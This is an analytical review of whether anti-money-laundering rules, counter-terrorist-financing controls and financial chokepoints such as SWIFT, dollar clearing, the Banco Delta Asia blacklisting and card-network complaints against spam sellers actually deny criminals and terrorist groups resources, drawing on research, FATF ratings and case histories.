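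Moneyness' *AML works, even if it intercepts less than 1% of criminal proceeds* (2023), a blog post, argues that the controls succeed when they make criminal money more expensive to move, even if none of it is seized. It calls the extra expense an "AML tax". It uses a study of six operations that smuggled drug money from the Netherlands to Colombia until Dutch police broke them up between 2003 and 2011. A typical shipment was €300,000. Exchanging the traffickers' small notes for €500 notes cost 3%, the courier took 2% to 3%, and the flights cost 0.5%. With lost shipments, the coordinators' pay and the brokers' profit, the total came to between 10% and 15%, and in one case to 17%. A bank transfer would have cost about 0.5%.

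The argument is sound but incomplete, and it probably overstates the effect of AML. Drug traffickers would want to hide their money from the police even if banks had no duty to ask about it, so some of the launderers' fee is due to the ban on drugs rather than to AML. One reader of the post also objected that the traffickers' loss is income for other criminals, the launderers. Sellers of a very profitable product can often afford the fee. In the model, the group that earned $100 million and needed $60 million could pay a launderer 15% and still have enough.

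To show whether controls are getting tighter, we would need the price of the same service over many years. The Dutch figure of 10% to 15% and the later American median of 8% don't show that laundering has become cheaper, because the Dutch figure covers only the smuggling of cash. The traffickers still had to get their euros into the Colombian banking system. Ferwerda complains that researchers often report the price of one step as if it were the price of the whole process. The two figures also come from different countries and crimes, and the periods they cover overlap.

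A falling price for laundering would be a bad sign for the controls, because it could mean that launderers face less risk or find it easier to reach a bank. But the price could also fall because new competitors are more efficient or make money from the other side of the deal, which is one explanation for the low fees of Chinese laundering networks. A high price may come from a lack of competition. Ferwerda argues that criminals struggle to find a launderer they can trust, so that many launderers have a near-monopoly in their area.

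### Why the system may be underperforming

Nazzari and Reuter (2025) review the research in *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* and find no evidence that money laundering is declining or becoming more difficult or expensive. Reuter told Maryland Today that the results were "somewhere between disappointing and wretched" (*Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist*).

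The absence of evidence is unsurprising because the data are so poor. If nobody knows how much money criminals laundered in 1989 or how much they launder now, a moderate fall could have gone unnoticed. The review is more convincing on why the controls would be expected to work badly. According to Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?*, which summarises the review, the rich countries that pressed others to adopt the system left out important parts of it at home. The United States, for example, did not fully include lawyers and estate agents. A cocaine wholesaler buying a house there might therefore never face the second set of checks that the FATF's standard is supposed to provide.

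Banks are the other weak point. Regulators have fined virtually every large bank in the United States and Western Europe for breaking AML rules, and Nazzari and Reuter say that in many cases the board of directors was involved. The fines may not deter banks enough. Studies of share prices suggest that large penalties either have no effect on a bank's value or slightly raise it, perhaps because investors are relieved that the matter is over. *The Global Anti-Financial Crime System is Broken*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, cites a 2022 ComplyAdvantage survey in which 79% of senior compliance managers said that their firms regularly chose to incur AML fines. ComplyAdvantage sells compliance software, so the exact figure needs some caution.

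Resource denial depends on suppliers being willing to turn down business, and banks seem to do this inconsistently. The same bank may be too strict with customers who bring in little money, such as small charities, and too lenient with profitable ones.

### The official scores

The FATF's assessors also rate most systems poorly. The Basel Institute, a Swiss anti-corruption organisation, converts their ratings on the 11 immediate outcomes into percentages. Average effectiveness was 30% in 2021 and 28% in 2023 and 2024. In Fracassi and colleagues' data, the average country scores 1.85 on a scale from 1 (low) to 4 (high). That is a little below "moderate", a rating that means a country needs major improvements.

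The Basel Institute's figures don't show that effectiveness is falling, although the Institute describes it that way. Its average covered 115 countries in 2021 and 178 in 2024, and the FATF's follow-up reports don't reassess effectiveness. The average fell because the 63 added countries scored lower, at about 24% if the earlier ratings stayed the same. A country that improved after its assessment would still have its old score.

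Technical compliance improved by an average of 12 percentage points in the 113 countries that had both an assessment and a follow-up report. Many governments have evidently passed the laws but not yet made them work. Governments score worst on investigating and prosecuting money laundering, at 20%. They score 21% on preventing the misuse of companies and trusts, and 22% on firms' own preventive measures. Confiscation scores 27%, although the FATF made asset recovery a priority in 2022 and 2023.

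Critics of the ratings point out that several high-scoring countries are popular places to hide and spend criminal wealth. Still, the low marks are some evidence of weak controls, because the assessors come from governments that support the system and have little reason to make it look worse than it is.

### What investigators get from the reports

The use of financial intelligence scores 34%, the third-highest of the 11 outcomes, behind international cooperation (44%) and the understanding of risks and coordination of policy (36%). This fits the strongest argument for AML, that it helps the police catch people. Even Pol accepts, in The Conversation's *A criminal asked to design anti-money laundering laws*, that suspicious transactions set off alerts and lead to arrests and seizures. Nazzari and Reuter, though otherwise very critical, find good American evidence that suspicious activity reports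 support investigations of drug traffickers and people smugglers. The reports often add details or corroborate what investigators already suspect.

In an Italian study of reports that firms filed between 2009 and 2021, one in 16 contained useful information for a criminal case already under way, and one in 99 led to a new investigation.

RUSI presents these as poor results, but they look better given that a report is only a suspicion and the bank clerk who files it doesn't know what the police are working on. Whether the results justify the expense depends on how serious the cases were and how many the police would have solved anyway, which the two ratios don't measure.

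The case for simply collecting more reports is much weaker. In Italy, reports seem to have become less accurate as their number grew. Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025) compared reports with money-laundering convictions across the European Union. According to RUSI's summary, they found that each additional report was associated with a smaller gain in convictions than the one before.

Banks have a reason to file even pointless reports, because regulators rarely object to them but may punish a bank for missing a suspicious payment. The number of reports is therefore a bad measure of success. Ferwerda noted in 2018 that the number could rise because criminals are laundering more or because banks are getting better at detecting laundering.

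The difficulty of laundering and the value of financial intelligence sometimes reinforce each other. In the 1980s, the Medellín cartel in Colombia had trouble finding people to launder its money, and it eventually accepted an offer from undercover American police posing as launderers.

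## Starving terrorist groups of funds

A terrorist group needs money to pursue other goals, whereas a drug cartel exists to make it. How much the group needs depends on whether it wants to carry out one attack or keep an organisation running for years. A single attack usually costs too little for financial controls to prevent, but an organisation is more vulnerable to them if its money comes from people who can refuse to provide it.

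### What an attack costs

According to Roth and colleagues, al Qaeda spent $400,000 to $500,000 on the attacks of 11 September 2001, and about $300,000 of this passed through the hijackers' American bank accounts, mainly to pay for flying lessons, travel and living expenses. In the last days before the attacks, the hijackers sent about $26,000 back to a contact in the United Arab Emirates, so they evidently had more than they needed. Reason's *Terror on a Budget* quotes the 9/11 Commission's staff as concluding that al Qaeda could easily have found the money elsewhere if it had lost one source of funds.

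The estimate leaves out the cost of the camps where al Qaeda chose and trained the hijackers because, as Roth and colleagues explain in an appendix to the 9/11 Commission's *Terrorist Financing Staff Monograph*, the camps existed independently of the plot. Excluding them is reasonable when estimating the cost of a single attack, but even a cheap attack may depend on an organisation that is expensive to run.

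Attacks in Europe have usually been much cheaper. *The financing of jihadi terrorist cells in Europe* (Oftedal, 2015) uses court documents and press reports to study the 40 best documented of 110 cells of militant Islamists that plotted attacks in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013. About three quarters of the plots cost less than $10,000, and only three cost more than $20,000. Seven cost less than $1,000, including some in which the attacker bought only a knife or an axe.

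The true costs were probably somewhat higher. Where the police broke up a plot, Oftedal counted only what the plotters had already spent, and she left out their food and lodging. Estimates for the same attack can also differ widely. She puts the cost of the 2004 Madrid train bombings at over $20,000, while the Washington Institute puts it at about $10,000. Part of the difference may come from the explosives, which are hard to price because the bombers traded drugs for them.

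Most of the cells raised this money in ordinary ways. In 58% of them, members drew on their own wages, welfare payments or savings. About a quarter had support from an international terrorist network, and 19 of the 40 paid for everything themselves. Only two received money from Islamic charities, which governments had watched closely since 2001. One of the two, a Birmingham cell, collected more than £13,000 on the street in a charity's name, kept most of it, and then lost £9,000 trading currencies.

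Over time the cells became more self-sufficient. None of the five cells from 1994 to 2001 paid entirely for itself, but 44% of those from 2002 to 2007 did, and 61% of those from 2008 to 2013. Oftedal thinks this is probably because stricter controls after 2001 made it harder for al Qaeda and similar groups to fund cells in Europe. She notes that this is only a correlation, and al Qaeda also lost its Afghan base in those years.

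If the controls did cause the change, they had mixed results. Self-funded cells planned cheaper attacks, and none of the three most expensive plots came from such a cell. But about 10 of the 19 self-funded cells carried out an attack, compared with about 4 of the 19 that had outside support. The self-funded cells tended to be smaller, their plans were simpler, and they had no financial links to known terrorists that might have exposed them. Cutting off outside money may therefore have led to cheaper, simpler plots that the police found harder to stop.

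### Islamic State

Islamic State, the jihadist group that seized much of eastern Syria and northern Iraq in 2013 and 2014, needed far more money than any of these cells. *Don't Follow the Money* (2017), a Foreign Affairs article by the terrorism scholar Peter Neumann, reports that the group's budget grew from less than $500 million in 2013 to $1.9 billion in 2014. About 90% of it came from newly captured territory, where six to eight million people lived. Neumann's account of the group's finances draws on a study by his university, King's College London, and the accountants Ernst & Young.

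Islamic State made the most money from looting. Its capture of Mosul, the largest city it held, probably yielded between $500 million and $1 billion from banks, shops and the property of people who had fled. Taxes, fees and tariffs added more than $300 million in 2014. At its peak in late 2014 and early 2015, the group also earned $1 million to $3 million a day from oil, although it used most of the oil itself. Groups that hold territory can tax a wide range of activities. FATF's *Comprehensive Update on Terrorist Financing Risks* (2025) lists road tolls, customs duties, vehicle registration and licences to dig for antiquities.

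Banks could do little about this. The people who paid Islamic State's taxes couldn't safely refuse. Few of them had bank accounts, and even large legitimate deals took place in cash. Early in 2016 the FATF acknowledged that the group relied on money from its own territory, yet according to Neumann, all of the FATF's proposals aimed to keep the group out of the formal financial system. Governments worldwide held less than $60 million in frozen assets from all terrorist groups combined in 2015, whereas Islamic State alone had a budget of up to $1.7 billion.

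Banks could still hinder Islamic State when it wanted to buy something abroad or move money out. The FATF points out that groups holding territory may need the formal financial system for such transfers, and that some captured areas keep financial ties with other countries. But refusing those transfers would not have stopped the group from paying local fighters in local cash.

Islamic State's budget had fallen below $1 billion by 2016, which Neumann attributes mostly to military action. From October 2015 an American-led coalition bombed the group's oil facilities, transport and cash stores. On one day in January 2016, the bombing destroyed tens of millions of dollars in banknotes. By November 2016, according to the coalition's own figures, Islamic State had lost 62% of its territory in Iraq and 30% in Syria. It had also lost an estimated 90% of its oil wells.

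Islamic State's funds would probably have fallen somewhat even without the bombing of its oil and cash. Looting was its largest source of money, and it lost that source when it stopped capturing cities. A group can empty a bank's vault only once, so looting is closer to savings than to income in the model of usable funds.

Its expenses had also grown. Before it held much territory, it mainly had to pay for fighters and weapons, but later it also had to run schools and hospitals and pay judges, teachers and street cleaners. So it could run short of cash in 2016 even if it still had more money than in 2013. Neumann says that the shortage weakened its army and made it less attractive to supporters. It is hard to tell how much of this was due to the shortage, because the army was also losing cities, which would have hurt it even if its fighters had been paid on time.

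This was resource denial on a large scale, but it worked because soldiers and aircraft took the resources away, and almost none of it required suppliers to turn down customers.

Islamic State still had money after it lost its territory. It had buried some of its cash in Iraq and Syria, and the FATF reports that it later dug up these reserves and smuggled them out. Bauer (2018), a former American Treasury official, warned Congress that the group might start kidnapping for ransom again as workers returned to the areas it had lost. Groups that lose territory also turn to online fundraising, where firms can at least see some of the money and could refuse to handle it.

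### Al Qaeda's donors

Al Qaeda depended on donors who could refuse to give. It received most of their donations during Ramadan and spent the money about as fast as it arrived. Roth and colleagues found no sign of a central reserve. In the model's terms, al Qaeda had an income but hardly any savings, so a year of poor fundraising should have hurt it.

Al Qaeda might have had a very large reserve if the Saudi government had not intervened. Osama bin Laden received around $1 million a year until 1993 or 1994. In 1994 the Saudi government made his family sell his share of the family company and put the proceeds into a frozen account. This denied him a fortune of roughly $300 million, the amount American officials wrongly believed for years that he had inherited and was living on. When he left Sudan in 1996, the Sudanese government apparently seized what he owned. He arrived in Afghanistan with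 practically nothing and took months to recover.

Two governments had badly damaged bin Laden's finances by controlling assets he couldn't move. But he found other funding by going back to wealthy Saudis he had met while fighting the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Just before the 2001 attacks, the CIA considered al Qaeda's cash flow steady and secure.

Governments later targeted the fundraisers who connected al Qaeda with its donors. Some donors knew where their money was going, while others thought they were giving to a charity or to the families of fighters. A government can stop both kinds of gift by arresting the fundraiser, without identifying every donor. Roth and colleagues conclude that arrests and deaths among the fundraisers reduced al Qaeda's income and made money harder and more expensive to raise and move.

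Al Qaeda could still pay for attacks fairly easily. Pressure on donors probably did more to limit the size of the organisation than its ability to carry out any one attack, though its effect is hard to separate from that of the war in Afghanistan, which also cut al Qaeda's expenses.

### Whether money limits attacks

Neumann concluded from this history that the war on terrorist financing had failed. Matthew Levitt and Katherine Bauer, who had both worked on terrorist financing at the Treasury, replied in Foreign Affairs' *Can Bankers Fight Terrorism* that this was "bad advice". They argued that nobody had expected financial tools to defeat terrorism on their own.

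Neumann first argues that money seldom limits attacks. He writes that no recent attack in Europe had cost more than $30,000, and that attackers could easily find such sums. The men who attacked the French magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in 2015 sold drugs and counterfeit shoes and took out fraudulent loans worth nearly $40,000, which was more than they needed. One of them had reportedly received $20,000 from a preacher in Yemen years earlier, but he had probably spent it by the time of the attack.

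Levitt and Bauer respond with cases in which terrorist groups did run short of money. In 2006 the Philippine group Abu Sayyaf reportedly dropped plans to bomb targets in Manila because it lacked the money. A year later al Qaeda's finance chief complained in a video that hundreds of volunteers were waiting to carry out suicide attacks but had no money for equipment. He was appealing for donations, so he had reason to exaggerate.

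Oftedal's study is better evidence because she didn't pick her cases to make this point. In almost a third of them, she found signs that the cell or some of its members were short of money. Saajid Badat, who was supposed to blow up an airliner in 2001, said he had agreed to take the bomb to Britain only because al Qaeda paid for a plane ticket he couldn't afford. Police recorded a member of another cell asking his friends in Denmark for more money while he was buying weapons in Sarajevo. Oftedal warns that some plotters may have pleaded poverty to excuse what they did.

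Neumann also overstates her findings. He writes that over 90% of the cells were "self-funded", but that is roughly the share that raised at least some of their own money, and slightly under half raised all of it. Outside support therefore mattered to more cells than his article implies.

None of this shows that bank controls caused the shortages, since young men with low incomes are often short of money anyway. Levitt and Bauer's best evidence of a link is the case of Ismail Issa, an Islamic State operative whom police arrested in 2013 on his way from Germany to Syria. The group had sent him to buy supplies with cash because its members had become afraid to collect bank transfers, so the controls had made it take a risk that it would otherwise have avoided.

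A cell that can't afford one attack may choose a cheaper one, and cheap attacks can kill many people. In Nice in 2016, a man killed 86 people by driving a rented lorry into a crowd, and the rental cost about $300. Money probably affects what kind of attack a cell attempts more than whether it attempts one. A shortage of a few thousand dollars might stop a bomb plot that requires travel, training and several people, but it won't stop an attacker who only needs to rent a vehicle.

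People disagree partly because they use different standards of success. Neumann says there is no evidence that the controls have ever thwarted a terrorist *campaign*. The bombings that Abu Sayyaf reportedly cancelled were individual attacks, and a group can lose several of those while its campaign continues. Neumann is right about campaigns, but preventing a few large bombings would still be worth a good deal.

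### Whether money trails find plotters

Neumann's second premise is that banks can't pick out a terrorist's payments without knowing who he is. To find a plot by its spending alone, they would have to investigate millions of transactions under $1,000. Levitt and Bauer object that he ignores how useful bank records become once investigators have a suspect, but they don't show that banks can find a plot without one.

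Their best example is from 2003. Payments between a suspected al Qaeda member and an unknown person in South-East Asia helped the American government find Riduan Isamuddin, the suspected organiser of the Bali bombing, which had killed 202 people the year before. They also credit financial intelligence with helping stop a 2006 plot to blow up airliners and a 2007 plot in Germany.

The 2006 case is less certain than they suggest. They say that the British authorities tracked large transfers, disguised as earthquake relief, from an Islamic charity to the suspects. Oftedal notes that an official inquiry found the charity unable to account for all its funds, but could neither prove nor disprove that any had gone to terrorism. She also lists the plot among five cases in which an American programme that searches records of international bank transfers helped investigators. Her source is the US Treasury,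 which runs the programme. The five include the Madrid and London bombings, where the help came too late to prevent the attacks.

In his answer to his critics, Neumann accepted that financial records can help track suspects and establish connections, especially after an attack. He quoted a former head of a Western intelligence agency who agreed but saw little point in much other work on terrorist finance. Neumann and his critics therefore agree on more than their tone suggests. Roth and colleagues had taken much the same view in 2004, and reported that attempts to build a financial profile of terrorist cells had failed.

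Whether the controls add enough to the records that banks would keep anyway remains in dispute. The 2001 hijackers left a clear trail under the older, looser rules, which suggests that investigators could do much of this work without the stricter ones. But records are less useful if the names on them are false, and stricter identity checks should make the names more reliable. Nobody in the exchange offers figures that would settle this. Neumann fairly complains that his critics rely on anecdotes, but his own support from former intelligence officials is also anecdotal.

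Even a very cheap attack may leave financial traces. In a paper for RUSI, Reimer and Redhead argue that European attackers who act without direction from a group can still produce usable financial intelligence. If a man suddenly empties his savings account or rents a lorry he has no use for, his bank may have a record of it. But thousands of harmless people do the same things, so the record mainly helps a detective who already suspects him.

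Levitt and Bauer also argue that finance ministries work with the rest of counter-terrorism. They say that financial data passed to the American military helped identify targets for the strikes on Islamic State's money. If so, Neumann divides the credit between military strikes and financial measures too sharply, though the data would have achieved little without the strikes.

The controls can harm people who have nothing to do with terrorism. After the 2001 attacks, authorities in several countries raided al-Barakaat, a Somali money-transfer company, and froze its assets because they believed it was funding terrorists. The FBI could not establish the link, even with access to the company's books. After the company's American agents sued, the United States returned most of the money it had frozen. Neumann reports that the last American bank still handling transfers to Somalia stopped in early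 2015, although 40% of Somalis depended on money from abroad.

In a 2022 essay for a special edition from ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, Bauer and Levitt later acknowledged that some of the gains hadn't lasted. They wrote that terrorists had gone back to older methods, including the abuse of charities, which the authorities had effectively curtailed for a time.

### The FATF's reports of 2025 and 2026

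The FATF's 2025 update was its first comprehensive report on terrorist financing in ten years. It drew on answers from 82 delegations and 842 submissions from companies, charities and researchers. The FATF now largely agrees with Neumann about where the money comes from. It calls control of territory one of the most important influences on a group's income, and it says that small cells and lone attackers need little money and little outside help. Lone attackers are often younger than before and fund themselves with wages, benefits, family support and petty crime. The FATF admits that these small sums are especially hard to detect.

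It also describes organisations that have become less centralised, with regional hubs handling money and local cells paying more of their own costs. The centre of terrorism has moved to sub-Saharan Africa, especially the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. Groups there can combine cash, natural resources and extortion where the state is weak, so the difficulties banks had with Islamic State are likely to recur.

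The FATF still mainly recommends that countries apply its standards better. In its last round of evaluations, 69% of jurisdictions had major or structural deficiencies in investigating, prosecuting and convicting people for terrorist financing. This figure covers only the work of police and courts, though supporters of the controls could take it to mean that most countries have never properly tried them. Better prosecutions would not by themselves reduce the taxes that an armed group collects in a town.

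The FATF has more recently turned its attention to online platforms. Terrorist groups use social media, messaging services and crowdfunding sites to ask for money, and some of these services have built-in payment features that bypass customer checks. In June 2026 the FATF approved a publication on detecting and disrupting terrorist financing through social media, messaging and streaming platforms. Its recommendations include working more actively with the companies.

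Social media and messaging platforms could catch appeals for funds that banks can't see. A bank that handles a $20 donation sees only a small payment, but a social media company may be able to read the appeal that prompted it. The company might then remove the appeal before thousands of people respond. However, the FATF's standards don't currently cover these platforms as such, so a platform that ignores an appeal doesn't face the penalties under those standards that make banks cautious. The FATF has instead proposed partnerships with the platforms.

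## Financial chokepoints and sanctions

A bank that moves dollars for a blacklisted customer may lose access to the American financial system. Governments have used this threat against North Korea and Iran, and card companies have used a smaller version of it against sellers of counterfeit goods.

A chokepoint is a service that many actors need and few firms supply, so a refusal by those firms is hard to get around. A government can pressure five suppliers more easily than 5,000. For the chokepoint to work, the service must also lack a good substitute, and the suppliers must stand to lose more by defying the regulator than by turning the customer away.

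A regulator can get banks to refuse a customer without banning anything, by making penalties larger or more likely. Suppose a bank earns $50,000 a year from a trading company's account and estimates a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that the account will lead to a $100 million penalty. The expected penalty is $100,000 a year, twice what the account earns, so the bank is better off closing it. If the account earned $5 million a year, the bank would probably keep it.

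### Dollar clearing and SWIFT

When an Italian firm pays a Japanese supplier in dollars, the two firms' banks normally go through correspondent banks in the United States. Those American banks settle the payment between themselves, a process called dollar clearing. They have to obey American law, so the American government can stop a payment between two foreigners. *Weaponized Plumbing*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, recounts that private banks had built this system by the late 1970s, led by people who hoped to escape political oversight.

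SWIFT, a cooperative of banks based near Brussels, carries payment instructions between banks but doesn't hold or move the money. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016 (Farrell and Newman, 2019, *Weaponized Interdependence*). Each new member made SWIFT more useful to the others. A bank that wanted to leave would have had to persuade the banks it dealt with to leave too.

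The political scientists Farrell and Newman argue that firms looking for efficiency tend to build networks in which most traffic passes through a few hubs. A state with authority over a hub can read the information that passes through it, which they call the "panopticon effect", or cut others off, which they call the "chokepoint effect". The Belfer Center's *Introducing New Paper Weaponized Interdependence* contrasts this with older sanctions, which relied on a country's power to close its own market. If the United States could close only its own market, Iran could trade with someone else.

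*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence by the bargaining advantage it gives a state, which makes it a theory of coercion. But a state that controls a network hub can also use the hub to deny a target resources, even if it wants nothing in return.

The state needs legal authority over the hub and officials who can give the hub orders. In 1992 the FATF asked SWIFT for records that might help trace illicit money. SWIFT refused, comparing itself to a telephone operator. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury concluded that it could compel SWIFT to hand over data, and SWIFT found this hard to resist because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. The United States also had plenty of internet hubs, but it had few legal means of making technology companies cut others off, and it used the hubs mainly for surveillance.

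Cutting Iran off from SWIFT in 2012 took both American and European pressure. In February a US Senate committee backed a measure that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT itself. The next month the EU prohibited financial messaging services from serving listed Iranian institutions, and SWIFT disconnected them. Farrell and Newman doubt that either side could have achieved this alone. But in 2018, after the United States abandoned the nuclear agreement with Iran, SWIFT disconnected important Iranian institutions even though the EU opposed this. SWIFT said it was protecting the stability of the financial system, but it also faced the threat of American sanctions. A supplier may therefore obey a foreign regulator over its own if the foreign regulator can do it more harm.

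### Banco Delta Asia

The American action against Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, did damage far out of proportion to the sum involved. In September 2005 the United States named the bank a "primary money laundering concern" under section 311 of the 2001 Patriot Act. The U.S. Treasury alleged that the bank had served North Korean agencies and front companies for more than 20 years, that some of these were involved in crime, and that the bank had helped North Korean agents make secret cash deposits and withdrawals worth millions of dollars. The bank's owner, Stanley Au, denied handling illicit business. Nautilus Institute's *Behind the Blacklisting of Banco Delta Asia* notes that the Treasury's published finding gave no specific details of the alleged crimes.

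Authorities in Macau froze 50 North Korean accounts at Banco Delta Asia, worth $24 million in total, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Banco Delta Asia Ruling Complicates North Korean Nuclear Deal*. Even a poor state could survive that loss, but the bank was North Korea's main route into international finance. After the freeze, foreign banks and companies became unwilling to do even legal business with the country.

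For 18 months from 2005, the United States only threatened to bar American banks from dealing with Banco Delta Asia. The ban came with the final rule of March 2007, which the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Finalizes Rule Against Banco Delta* (2007) announced, though the Heritage Foundation writes as if Washington had imposed it in 2005. In December 2005, FinCEN's *Guidance to Financial Institutions on the Provision of Banking Services* (2005) also warned American institutions that North Korea might be looking for banking services elsewhere.

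A foreign bank that took over the North Korean accounts would have gained one small customer and risked losing the dollar accounts that its other customers depended on. North Korea couldn't pay enough to make the risk worthwhile, and the United States didn't have to threaten each bank separately.

In March 2006, American officials told a North Korean delegation that the action against Banco Delta Asia was a regulatory measure and not a sanction, according to *Treasury Briefs North Korea on U.S. Financial System Protections* (2006). But by the following year, the frozen money was part of the nuclear negotiations. The Washington Times (2007) reported that the United States had promised, in an agreement on 13 February, to resolve the dispute over the accounts within about a month. The Treasury issued its final rule against the bank on 14 March, and five days later the American government decided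 to release the North Korean money, which Zagaris (2007), in *U.S. Treasury Finalizes Rule Cutting Off Banco Delta Asia*, puts at $25 million.

The United States then had trouble returning the money. *Banco Delta Asia, North Korea's Frozen Funds*, an account very critical of the American action, says that Banco Delta Asia was willing to transfer the funds but other banks were too afraid of the United States to accept them. McGlynn's *Financial Sanctions and North Korea* reports that a Russian bank eventually took them, which allowed the nuclear talks to resume. According to NK News' *US lifts sanctions against Macao bank accused of North Korea money laundering*, the United States did not lift its measure against Banco Delta Asia until 15 years after the original finding, following the settlement of a lawsuit.

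This was a limited success as resource denial. Banks stopped doing business with North Korea without being ordered to, at little cost to the United States. But North Korea carried out its first nuclear test in October 2006, while the accounts were frozen, and recovered the money the next year. It's also unclear how much trade it lost or whether its weapons programme went without anything it needed.

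The banks' fear was less useful for coercion, which requires a believable promise to lift the pressure. The American government could promise to release the funds, but it couldn't easily persuade banks that handling them was safe.

### Card payments for spam

Around 2010, junk e-mail advertised large quantities of counterfeit medicines, software and luxury goods. The senders usually worked on commission for operations that ran the online shops and collected the money. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) reports that one large online pharmacy received more than 95% of its revenue through payment cards.

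A card sale involves the buyer, the bank that issued the card, a network such as Visa, the seller, and the seller's bank, or acquiring bank. The acquiring bank has to cover the loss if buyers dispute their payments and the seller has vanished. Many banks therefore refuse risky sellers such as online pharmacies. Those that accept them charge more and often withhold 10% of the seller's revenue for three to six months.

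In a study published in 2011, researchers made 76 purchases from sites advertised in spam and used information from their card issuers to trace which banks received the payments. They found that three acquiring banks handled the payments for sites advertised in over 95% of the spam for medicines, software and replica luxury goods. A seller could replace a lost web address within minutes for a few dollars, but replacing a lost bank might take weeks, and the seller might also forfeit hundreds of thousands of dollars in withheld revenue.

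Brand owners soon tried to exploit this weakness. An investigator would make a test purchase, trace the acquiring bank and complain to the card network, which could fine the bank if it kept the seller. Visa had introduced tougher rules and larger fines in June 2011. McCoy and colleagues followed 40 sales operations over two years, completed 429 orders and obtained the dates of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the seller's merchant account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint.

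The researchers then looked at whether they could still buy from a seller whose account had gone out of use.

| What happened next | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Payment through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Payment through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further successful purchase | 18% | 21% |

Complaints clearly drove sellers to new banks, but overall they hardly changed the share of sellers who could no longer take payments. For counterfeit software, purchases stopped after 38% of the accounts with complaints, compared with 18% of the others. For medicines, the figures were 13% and 18%, so the sellers with complaints did slightly better. The samples are small, with only 16 software accounts in the complaint group, but the results fit what the sellers were writing.

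In late 2011 one large software manufacturer complained about every seller it could find, and did so again whenever a seller found a new bank. Banks had no reason to accept a client who would immediately draw a complaint. Sellers began announcing that they were closing, and a participant in a Russian-language forum claimed that they all had. At least two kept their banks by dropping that manufacturer's products and selling counterfeits of other brands. One of the Latvian banks that the software sellers used also collapsed around then for unrelated reasons, so the complaints may not have caused all the disruption.

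The medicine sellers were richer and faced a less thorough campaign. To keep out investigators, some began asking new customers for identity documents, and one asked for a prescription. This also put off real customers. One advertiser complained that only about 10% of his orders were going through. Others disguised the type of goods they sold, which exposed them and their banks to heavier penalties.

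Krebs on Security (2012) suggested that brand owners could do more against the counterfeit trade than tougher laws would. A test purchase cost a few tens of dollars, while losing an account could cost the seller more than $1 million. That advantage narrowed as rogue payment processors built systems to block test purchases while letting real orders through. *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, a later USENIX conference talk, describes these systems and calls the processors' services essential to the counterfeit shops' continued profits. Like money launderers, the processors made money because controls had made ordinary banking hard to get.

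Payment controls worked against spam partly because the buyers weren't very determined. Sellers who lost their card processing tried PayPal, Bitcoin and other methods, apparently without success, because shoppers could easily go to another site that took cards. Victims of ransomware, malicious software that locks a computer's files until the owner pays, have no such alternative. If the attacker asks for cryptocurrency, a desperate victim will learn how to use it, and the payment doesn't need an acquiring bank. The results for spam are therefore weak evidence about whether card networks could stop extortion.

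### How often sanctions succeed

Sanctions on states have a poor reputation, mainly because of counts of how often the target gave in. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report success in a third of cases, which is close to the best-known count, by the economist Gary Hufbauer and his co-authors. The political scientist Robert Pape argued in 1997 that Hufbauer's count was far too high. He accepted only a handful of the claimed successes and rejected many of the others because he thought military force had settled the matter.

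Neither side in that dispute measured whether sanctions denied a government resources, so sanctions that stopped it from buying parts for its missiles would count as a failure if it still refused every demand.

Iran's disconnection from SWIFT is easier to judge as coercion than as resource denial. Iran's foreign minister made the lifting of sanctions a condition of the 2015 nuclear agreement, and Farrell and Newman report that restoring access to SWIFT was a key part of the deal. This is good evidence that the disconnection hurt Iran, but it doesn't show how much money Iran lost. The EU also stopped buying Iranian oil in 2012, so any fall in income had more than one cause.

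Russia has been a harder target. In 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU cut several large Russian banks off from SWIFT but left others connected so that European countries that didn't yet want to stop buying Russian energy could keep paying for it. Russia could also sell its oil elsewhere. As Farrell and Newman had pointed out before the war, the world oil market has many buyers and sellers and no single point of control. A financial chokepoint can make it slower and more expensive for an oil exporter to get paid, but it doesn't remove the oil or the demand for it.

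### De-risking and the grey list

In the example of the bank and the trading company, the bank didn't base its decision on whether the company had done anything wrong. An honest company with an address or line of business that the bank considers risky may lose its account for the same reason as a launderer.

Careful checks could distinguish legitimate charities from those that finance terrorism, but the checks cost money. If a small charity's account earns a bank $500 a year and checking its partners abroad costs $2,000, the bank loses money even if the charity is blameless. It is cheaper to close the accounts of every charity that works in dangerous countries. Rules that require only careful checks can therefore lead to these blanket closures, known as de-risking.

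De-risking can also affect entire countries, because correspondent banks may avoid those on the FATF's grey list. IMF researchers found that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP after a country is listed, which would be $3.8 billion for a $50 billion economy. The exact figure is uncertain because grey-listed countries often have other problems that would worry investors, and it is difficult to separate the effects of those problems from the effect of the listing.

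This does not necessarily contradict Fracassi and colleagues' finding that foreign direct investment rose after FATF assessments. They studied assessments in general, and most assessed countries are not on the grey list at any given time. Investors may welcome better controls and still avoid a country that the FATF has publicly criticised.

Grey-listing is meant to push governments to improve their laws, and it gives them a strong reason to do so. But it is a very poorly targeted way to deny resources, because most of the lost capital would have gone to people who don't launder money. If de-risking leads customers to move to services that keep worse records, governments can also lose the information that Farrell and Newman's panopticon effect depends on.

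### Whether use wears a chokepoint out

A government that keeps cutting others off from a network gives them a reason to build another one. Farrell and Newman expect states to stay in a network only while its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. In 2014, when Western governments were considering disconnecting Russia from SWIFT, Vladimir Putin said that more countries were setting up alternative payment systems and that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". In 2018 Germany's foreign minister proposed European payment channels that the United States would find harder to block.

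Farrell and Newman worry more about losing allies than about rivals leaving. European governments already control some important hubs and could build others more credibly than rivals could. They have put up with American pressure because they shared most of its aims, but the dispute over Iran in 2018 showed that this could change.

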